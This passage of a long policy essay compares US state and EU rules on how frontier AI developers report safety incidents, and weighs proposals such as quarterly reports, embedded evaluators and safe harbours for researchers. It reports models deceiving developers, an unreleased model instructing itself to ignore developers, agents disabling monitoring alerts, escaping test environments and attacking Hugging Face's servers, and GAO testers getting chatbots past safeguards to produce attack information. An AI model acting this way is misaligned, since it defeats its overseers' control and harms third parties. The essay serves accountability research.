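| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
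| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The 24-hour reports go to the police or another suitable authority. Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but in all three states only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, can be fined for failing to report.

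The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that face them. A single $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, or 3%.

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with its own act on 6 July. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads most of that act as taking effect in 2027, which would include its rules on safety reports and incidents.

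Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. That is probably right, and it spares companies from writing three different reports. But New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident almost word for word, so an event that falls outside one law's definition will usually fall outside the other two.

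### California's three channels

SB 53 gives companies separate channels for telling the public about a new model, telling the state about an incident, and telling the state about risks from internal use.

Frontier developers report publicly through a transparency report, which they must publish before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card containing all this information meets the requirement.

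This rule would have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, assuming the model was above the computing threshold. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, whatever the company calls the release. Google's "experimental" label would therefore not have delayed the deadline, and the model's first card would have been 22 days late.

It is less clear whether early access for selected customers counts as deployment, because deployment doesn't include giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders 13 days before everyone else and planned to use their feedback to adjust the guardrails, so it could argue that this was evaluation. But the defenders presumably wanted the model for their own work, which suggests it was deployment.

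Companies also have some say over which updates need a report, since a large developer's safety framework must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require one. A company can redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. These redaction rules are stricter than the voluntary pledges, which let companies leave things out without saying so.

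The second channel is for critical safety incidents, which a developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". Suppose a red-teamer sees the relevant facts on 1 June and a committee concludes on 20 June that they amount to an incident. The company might argue that its deadline is 5 July, not 16 June. Illinois closes this loophole by starting its 72-hour reporting period when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's law also uses that moment, but it offers the company's own "determination" as an alternative and doesn't specify which prevails.

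The third channel covers internal deployment. Every three months, a large developer must send the same office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It may choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing, though in New York the regulator must agree to the change. The summaries cover risk assessments, so they need not include individual failures.

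California's public records law exempts both incident reports and internal-use summaries. Beginning in 2027, the state will produce an anonymised summary of incidents each year. A company can therefore report to the state on time without its users or victims finding out what it reported.

### When is deception an incident?

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

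- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single event. The event must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

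The remaining kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only when the deception happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The exemption for evaluations makes sense because red-teamers who test for deception are trying to produce it, and a company that had to file an incident report every time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. Apollo's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra would falsify data are probably exempt, but the results belong in the transparency report if they are part of the company's assessment of catastrophic risk.

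But the exemption doesn't cover everything that happens during testing. If a company is measuring how well a model hacks and the model hides its activity from the monitors, the exemption doesn't cover that deception, because the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking. Nor does it cover deception during training or everyday internal work. OpenAI disclosed in September that an unreleased relative of Astra had written itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If they did so by deceiving OpenAI, that comes closer to the legal definition than almost anything else the company has disclosed.

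Whether OpenAI had to report it then depends on the second condition. A model that switches off an alert to finish a coding task sooner is behaving badly but may not make a billion-dollar disaster more likely. The company makes that judgement first. If it concludes that the risk hasn't materially increased, it files nothing, so the state has no report to dispute.

### The EU's Model Report

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for severe risks specific to the most capable models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have them. The code is a voluntary way to meet these duties. A company that doesn't sign it, as Meta declined to in 2025, must comply with the act another way.

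Signatories give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. This report is much more thorough than California's transparency report. In it, the company must justify accepting the model's risks and explain how it decided to go ahead. It must also supply all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe the access and resources its testers had. Staufer and colleagues found that published evaluation reports were especially weak on testers' access and resources. Requiring all relevant results also addresses the file drawer problem, at least for the regulator.

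A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and anything about the model that changes the wider risks. Fifteen business days from the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro ended on 15 April 2025. Google published its first model card on 16 April, so a full report on the same schedule would have been a day late even with this extension.

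A signatory must also update the report if something, such as a serious incident or a near miss, undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. It must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. Reports on its most capable models generally need an update at least every six months.

The public gets much less information than the regulator does. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code sets no deadline for publishing it. Europe's regulator should therefore know more about a new model than California's does, but California gives the public a firmer right to a report on release day.

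Deadlines for serious incidents start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm | Initial report due |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

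Companies have more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, presumably because a breach can spread in the meantime, while a model's part in a death is often hard to establish. In all of these cases, a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the deadline. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

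Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* warns that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives companies some leeway. The European Commission published a template for incident reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template lists the facts companies should supply, but such a list doesn't settle how bad a breach has to be to count as "serious".

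### Three cases

The table applies these rules to a failed test, a break-in and the German wiki. It treats all the state laws as if they were already in force.

| Case | State laws | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-team test fails before release | A summary at deployment if the test assessed catastrophic risk, otherwise nothing | Results in the Model Report if relevant to systemic risk |
| Test breaches an outside company | Nothing, unless the model's deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious and the act covers the test |
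| Agents take over a dormant wiki | Almost certainly nothing | Probably nothing, or at most an updated Model Report |

**A failed test.** In the invented e-mail case, the company published its system card three weeks after releasing a model that could leak a customer's order history. Under SB 53 a frontier developer would have had to publish by release day, but it could have left the e-mail flaw out entirely. A leaked order history is nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. (If real customers' data leaked, ordinary data-protection law could require a notice.)

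A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is different because it concerns a catastrophic risk. Even then, a summary of the results might give only the figure from after a problem was fixed. For example, SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade biosecurity screening, and OpenAI corrected this before release. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company must report such intermediate results. A company that abandons a model after a bad test doesn't have to produce a transparency report, because it never deploys the model.

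The same limit excludes most of the harms users and parents have complained about. None of the state laws would have required a disclosure about OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, Sol's deletion of people's files or Meta's chatbot tests.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, but nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach could be reportable only as deception. The exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't apply, because the models were taking a hacking test. A lawyer could argue that the models showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe by escaping their environment and attacking a real company. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that breaking out through a software flaw isn't a deceptive technique against the developer. If the duty to report did apply, the deadline in California was 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI connected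 its models to the breach. New York's and Illinois's rules would have made it 23 July.

The European code fits this case much better, because it specifically mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report, and it told the public on 21 July. In the Irregular cases, Anthropic and OpenAI each published six days after learning of their models' break-ins, one day past the code's five-day limit, though they may have told the AI Office earlier. Google took about seven weeks to confirm its incidents publicly. It thought they had done no harm, so it may have concluded that they weren't serious enough to report to anyone.

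OpenAI's agents posted on a wiki that anyone could edit. This injured nobody, and it would be hard to call it a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to property. But the agents used the wiki to share ways of escaping their test environments, which a regulator would have wanted to know. OpenAI might have had to mention the incident as a near miss when updating a Model Report, but it would have had no fixed deadline, and the report would have gone to regulators in Brussels.

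Even where one of these incident rules applies, it requires the company to report to an authority, not to the victim. The wiki's moderator would still have been deleting posts without knowing whose agents had written them. SB 53 lets members of the public report a critical safety incident themselves, but that helps only if they can tell that a frontier model was involved.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

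The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, Fortune reported. The complaint relied on SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own safety frameworks, and did not concern a late report.

OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber capability. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, and OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, SB 53. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

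That makes the accusation hard to judge from outside. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and tested whether the model met its conditions. But the Midas Project could make a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its rating of the model, which gave outsiders something to check even without an inspection.

Under SB 53, a company is not liable for a false statement it made reasonably and in good faith, but there is no such exception for failing to follow its own framework. A company with an ambiguous framework could still avoid liability, since a court might accept the company's reading. A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the state's Attorney General can seek the law's penalties.

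### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His office had announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds on its title page: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, an old doctrine that states have used against polluters and opioid makers. SB 53 is not listed there. The Unfair Competition Law suits the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, while public nuisance suits the claim that its tests endanger anyone with a computer on the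 internet.

The state may have chosen the Unfair Competition Law because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that OpenAI promised secure, closely monitored testing and didn't provide it, without having to show that a catastrophe happened or nearly happened. The state might still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice.

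The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). One defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe as much as a single maximum fine under SB 53. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, they would owe $400,000 together, but if it counted every customer who had read a misleading promise, the sum could be far larger. The court orders that California wants matter more, because they would make OpenAI stop the practices, give up any profits from them and remove the danger.

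Disclosure is central to California's complaint against OpenAI. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. California also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

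If the count is right, there were more than 50 losses of control that the public hadn't heard about. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it shouldn't have, and others may still be in OpenAI's disclosure process. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a date and a one-line description for each.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying such behaviour, and would keep working with Bonta's office. The version in Smalley's article adds that OpenAI had notified the affected organisations. The complaint about being singled out has some force, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also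 broke into outside systems. But it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI withheld information from investigators, and no court has ruled on any of these claims.

If the suit leads to penalties for safety promises that turn out to be false, companies' lawyers may advise them to promise less. SB 53 limits how much they can cut back, because it still requires large developers to publish a framework and a transparency report.

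### The European inquiries

The European Commission has stronger legal powers but has been slower to act. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

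Both companies could argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to the tests. The act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this covers the 2026 incidents. That argument looks good for the more powerful model in the Hugging Face attack, a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also named in its notice, because Sol had been on general sale since 9 July, two days before the attack began.

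The Commission can point to the code, in which signatories agree to manage risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it is meant to implement. The Commission could also argue that the exclusion exists to protect laboratory experiments and so doesn't cover an attack on a real company's servers. The act says that testing in real-world conditions isn't excluded, but it defines this as deliberate testing of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't fit an accidental escape well.

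If the lawyers are right, regulators may not be able to enforce the code's five-day deadline in the case where it would have been most useful in 2026. A company would have to report a cyberattack by a model it sells, but not one by a stronger model still in training.

### Whose evidence?

All these regulators depend heavily on what the companies tell them. California can't prove that an incident report was late without knowing when the company discovered the incident, and that date is in the company's records. The quarterly summaries describe the company's own assessments. SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections, so the Attorney General used a subpoena, which he says produced little.

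Other states have relied on public accounts and have sometimes gotten them wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but according to OpenAI, the prototype escaped from a test. The difference matters legally because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a model.

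From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent firm to audit them every year. Neither the firm nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must give the firm access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This should make it harder for a developer to publish a reassuring summary of an alarming internal assessment.

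The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks and safety reports, while the 72-hour rule for reporting incidents is in a separate section. Auditors would check whether the company has a process for identifying incidents, but the act doesn't explicitly require them to check whether each one was reported on time. Although the auditor sees everything, the Illinois General Assembly let companies redact the copy they show to the state.

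Legislators dropped audit requirements and whistleblower protections from New York's final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the New York office can write new rules and consider further reporting requirements, including for information after an incident, so it could fill some gaps without waiting for the legislature.

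The EU has the best tools for checking what a company reports. The AI Office can ask for more samples from an evaluation, request documents that signatories must keep for at least ten years, and test the model itself. But it may not have enough staff. In 2025, the chairs of the code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also complained that nobody there had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

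### What whistleblowers add

An employee can tell a regulator that a company hasn't filed a required report, which a filing system can't do. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the claim but doesn't have to be right.

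An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that reporting was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a tougher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors each quarter, except that a report doesn't go to any officer or director accused in it.

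This protection covers more than the incident rules do, because breaking the company's own framework counts as a violation of SB 53. A red-teamer who saw managers skip a test the framework required could report it directly to the Attorney General without having to show that anyone had been hurt.

SB 53's protection would have done less for someone at OpenAI who wanted to warn the wiki's moderator. Posts on a wiki are hardly a catastrophic danger, and unless OpenAI had broken its framework or another law, there may have been no violation to report. The protection also doesn't cover telling a journalist or the victim, so it wouldn't have applied to the two anonymous people who told Reuters about the wiki. Outside evaluators don't easily fit the law's definition of who is protected, which refers to employees, so a confidentiality agreement may still prevent them from disclosing a flaw they found.

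Illinois will have similar protections from 2027. In Europe, the code's chairs thought existing law left gaps and asked the AI Office for a dedicated channel that allows anonymous communication. The Commission opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Signatories to the code list not retaliating against staff as an example of a healthy risk culture, which is a much weaker protection than a right to sue.

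## Which changes would make disclosure faster and easier to check?

California already requires a safety report by release day. But outsiders still learn little about the months when a company uses a model internally, and they have few ways to check what it publishes. Some proposals would change when reports are due. Others would let evaluators into the company, protect people who test models from outside, or make missing results obvious.

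### When should a report fall due?

Suppose a company starts using a new model for its own research on 1 February and releases it on 1 June. Its staff make four discoveries:

- 20 January, in tests before internal use: the model tries to break out of its test environment.
- 10 March, during internal use: it switches off a monitor.
- 20 May, in red-teaming: a tester finds a jailbreak.
- 20 June, after release: it deletes some users' files.

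A law could require a public report at release, 30 days after release, at the end of every quarter, or when internal use begins. The table shows how many days pass between each discovery and its publication, assuming the company reports everything it knows on the due date and publishes nothing at any other time.

| Discovery | At release (1 June) | 30 days later (1 July) | Quarterly (31 March, 30 June) | At internal deployment (1 February) |
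| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escape attempt | 132 | 162 | 70 | 12 |
| Monitor switched off | 83 | 113 | 21 | Not covered |
| Jailbreak | 12 | 42 | 41 | Not covered |
| Deleted files | Not covered | 11 | 10 | Not covered |

If the company reports at internal deployment, outsiders learn about the model four months before they can use it, but the report goes out of date within weeks unless the company also has to update it. If the company reports at release, users learn about the jailbreak on the day they get the model, but everyone else is unaware of the monitor problem for 83 days, while the model might be breaking into servers. With the 30-day grace period, users wait longer, but the company can include what went wrong in the first weeks of public use.

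Quarterly reports look good in this example partly because of the dates. If the tester had found the jailbreak on 1 July and the company had released the model on 10 July, users would have gone 82 days without a warning. A real company would also need a few weeks after the end of each quarter to write the report.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, prefers quarterly reports to reports tied to each model release. He argues that companies already rush before a launch. If a missing report can delay the launch, staff will be under heavy pressure to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers, and safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to write it. He also thinks most of the risk comes from companies' internal use of their models, so a report at release comes after much of the danger has already arisen. Tying reports to release could also lead people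 to treat a model as harmless until then.

Greenblatt wouldn't start the duty at internal deployment either, because that would make the rush worse and companies would resist describing models they hadn't released. He would have the quarterly reports cover an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than the public ones and the company had used it for some time. He would also let companies delay publication, probably by a few months, so they didn't have to reveal their next product.

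This approach often uses results from one model as evidence about the next. Greenblatt accepts that it works only if progress is fairly gradual and safety measures have some margin, and that faster progress would call for more frequent reports. At the pace of Google's releases in November 2026, several models could come out between two quarterly reports. Monthly reports would help, but they would bring back some of the rush.

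The reply to Greenblatt is that companies made their promises about public releases, and release is when outsiders have leverage, because customers, journalists and lawmakers are paying attention and can embarrass a company that has published nothing. If nobody holds companies to those promises, promises about internal use won't mean much either. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute, some of Google's critics were less concerned that the report was late than that the delay suggested Google hadn't tested the model properly before release.

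The corrections to Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and to OpenAI's Astra card are some evidence that release-day reports are rushed. But long technical documents often contain mistakes, and reports with a quarterly deadline can be rushed too.

Companies could evade any of these dates by calling a release "experimental", putting off an awkward test until the quarter has ended, or describing months of internal use as testing. This would be harder if they had to publish a notice on release day and also report quarterly on internal use. The notice would briefly list serious known flaws and unfinished tests, with the full report due within 30 days. California already has a version of the quarterly requirement, but the summaries go to the state and stay confidential. Publishing redacted copies would take little extra work, since companies already have to write the summaries.

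### Would reporting duties delay new models?

A company that can't release a model without a report may release it later. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that such delays can increase the danger. Companies use their newest models to help build the next ones. If a model with bad goals does that work, its successor may have bad goals too, and testing the successor just before release may be too late. A long wait before release also widens the gap between the models the company has and the models everyone else knows about. The essay therefore recommends delaying public deployment only if the company also slows development and internal use.

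The essay lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among measures that have delayed releases or could do so. It takes no firm position on whether such policies do more harm than good, and it concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and that an early release helps rivals with their own research.

The argument is stronger against long safety reviews than against reporting. The essay's clearest example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had used internally since 24 February and voluntarily kept from the public for four months. A report that takes an extra week to write widens the gap much less. Still, the concern is a good reason to allow a grace period for the full report, so that paperwork alone never delays a model's public release.

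*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. The study tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation. The main obstacle was data-protection law, especially on training with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, and no public release in the first five months of 2026 came late to either market.

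This is mildly reassuring. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models covered only ten months of the data, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The comparison with the United States would also miss any model that a company delayed everywhere at once, and a company might respond to California's law that way.

### What should companies disclose about internal models?

Quarterly reports are useful only if companies must include specific information. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) complain that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about internal models companies should disclose or make public. They propose disclosures in four categories. The right-hand column below adds a way a company could answer truthfully and still tell readers very little.

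| Category | Examples of what to disclose | An uninformative answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills; share of internal computing used by these models | A high score on a test that every recent model passes |
| Use | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to training code that an expert reviews | A figure that counts a quick glance as a review |
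| Safeguards | Monitoring methods; whether staff have tried to make the model fool its monitors | A description of the test without the result |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rough number of employees with access | A list of rules, but not how often anyone broke them |

The proposal counts a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety tests, even if the public can use it too. A company therefore couldn't escape the duty by selling access to a few customers.

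Disclosure could reveal business plans, and news that a company had moved much of its computing to internal research could make rivals speed up. Details of the monitors could help an attacker, or the model itself, get around them. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. They also propose that companies report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They think this would add little work, because companies already run the same tests for public releases.

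Some companies have published such information voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed test results for Claude Mythos Preview, including a large jump in cyber capability, before releasing it. It also reported that staff using the model felt about four times as productive on average. Such disclosure is therefore feasible, but companies are more likely to volunteer impressive facts than embarrassing ones.

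The list's most serious omission is a count of incidents. It covers whether staff have channels for reporting incidents, but not how many they reported. If OpenAI had published a quarterly table of incidents and the outside organisations affected, the public could have learned of its more than 80 losses of control long before California's lawsuit. Companies could still shrink the count by defining an incident narrowly, so someone outside the company needs to see the records.

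### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would usually work in the company's offices, where they could examine its monitoring systems, read incident reports and interview staff. Most outside evaluators now test a version of the model remotely, which can show whether it will write malicious code but not whether anyone reads the resulting alerts.

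In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models that had attacked Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There were also so many records that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

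The Anthropic pilot is better evidence than the OpenAI one because Rein found weaknesses that the company could fix before they led to an incident. The evaluators at OpenAI arrived after the attack, so they could only help explain it. Both pilots were small, and neither can show how well an evaluator would do after a year inside a company that had tired of the arrangement.

Control of the final report matters as much as access. A company could allow no publication, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators write a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad, and the evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. For example, if an evaluator found that a monitor misses 30% of attacks when the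 model hides its instructions in computer code, the company could remove the description of the trick but not the 30% figure.

The company would also have to publish its response, including which recommendations it planned to adopt. Serious unresolved problems would go to its board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues want the worst cases to eventually go to a government. A board is a weak forum in Bovens's terms because it belongs to the company, so governments should be involved soon.

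The arrangement has drawbacks for the company. Evaluators will see trade secrets, staff will lose time answering questions, and lawyers will worry about what the evaluators might have to reveal in court. A company that wants to limit its exposure could move risky work outside the agreed scope, tidy up before a scheduled visit or refuse access on security grounds. Continuous assessment would make tidying up harder. Charnock and colleagues also propose requiring the company to give the evaluators a reason for each refusal, and the evaluators could publish how often it refused.

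The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, but only Anthropic's chief executive committed to an ongoing arrangement, and both could withdraw their promises. In December 2026, California lawmakers proposed stationing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

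California has begun to regulate who can do such work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September, one on designating independent verification organisations and the other on registering AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up the register by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not audit compliance with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. Registration should keep out unqualified auditors, but if the state approves very few auditors, companies will be able to blame the shortage for late audits.

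### Do outsiders publish faster?

Independent testers can be slow to publish. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its report is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the tests used a survey from April, so the results took about five to seven and a half months to reach the public. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro much faster.

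GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that two of the chatbots produced information for building and detonating a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for attacking the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. GAO triggered safeguards in all four, such as refusals or account suspensions, but got around them with common techniques.

GAO spent part of the time checking whether the plans were viable. Its investigators interviewed experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested locations. This made the report much more convincing than chat logs alone would have been. The checking doesn't explain why the report was released 33 days after its date. Most of that delay may have come from GAO's policy of letting the members of Congress who request a report hold it for up to 30 days.

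The delay made the report less useful, because the companies could reply that their products had changed since the tests. GAO also didn't reveal which chatbot had produced which plan. This was fair to the companies, since each chatbot was tested on only one of the two scenarios, but a parent or business couldn't use the report to choose between the chatbots.

The report did show a risk that the companies' own figures would have missed. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policies, yet GAO judged the information from the whole conversation viable for an attack. A company that grades responses one by one can report a very low failure rate for a chatbot that a patient attacker can still exploit.

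A government tester may also never publish its findings. WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had not released results from a two-day red-teaming exercise in October 2024, in which a few dozen researchers found 139 ways to make AI systems misbehave. According to the magazine's sources, NIST held back several AI documents because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, NIST did not withhold the findings to protect the public.

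Other outside testers have been much quicker. The UK institute took a week to report its own testing incident, and SecureBio published its work on GPT-6.2 Astra 15 days after the model's release. Independent testers are more likely to publish embarrassing results, but they don't always do so quickly. Outside testers, including public agencies, should therefore set a publication date before they start. This would reduce their flexibility, and they could still meet the date with an empty summary, but readers would know when to ask for the rest.

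### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

GAO risked little by breaking a chatbot's terms of use, but a university researcher who opened accounts under false names and kept pressing after the chatbot refused could lose the accounts or receive a letter from the company's lawyers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies give researchers a "safe harbour" by promising not to sue them or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing that follows disclosure rules.

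The obvious risk is that attackers will claim to be researchers. GAO's investigators got their plans by posing as ordinary users, so the chatbots are not good at detecting who is asking or why. A university or other independent body could vet researchers in advance, but companies would then know which accounts were theirs and might give those accounts stricter safeguards, making the product look safer than it is. This is technically easy, since companies already treat accounts differently. For example, Brinsa quotes a letter to GAO from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about its "unique moderation policies for registered, paid US account holders". Some covert testing will therefore always be necessary, and a safe harbour should protect it after the fact if the researcher behaved responsibly.

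A safe harbour can also fail if the company decides what counts as good faith. The company could require researchers to agree never to publish in exchange for protection from lawsuits, which would keep the public uninformed. A fixed embargo, as in coordinated disclosure, would prevent this by letting researchers publish once it ends.

Shared flaw reporting would let a researcher file one report that reaches every affected developer. FLARE-AI, the proposal mentioned earlier, is one attempt to standardise such reports. In GAO's tests, common techniques worked against all four chatbots, which shows why shared reporting is needed. A researcher who finds one of those techniques currently has to work out whom to contact at each company, and might tell only the company whose chatbot she was using.

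A shared system would also record when each company received the report. Outsiders wouldn't have to rely on a vendor to volunteer that date, as they did in the Irregular case, and a company couldn't easily claim to have learned of a flaw later than it did.

Someone would have to pay staff to sort the reports, many of them duplicates or written by AI. The database would attract thieves because it would contain working attacks on every major model. A company could dismiss a report by deciding that the behaviour was intended. Such a system can work for conventional software flaws, as their shared identification numbers show, but there is little evidence yet that it can work for behavioural flaws, where two researchers may disagree on whether they have found the same one.

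### Registering tests in advance

A report published on time can still omit the tests that went badly. In the earlier example, a company ran ten batches of 20 harmful prompts and published only the batch with no failures. If it had first filed a plan with an outside body, naming the model version, the ten batches and the date by which it would publish, readers would have seen that the results of nine batches were missing.

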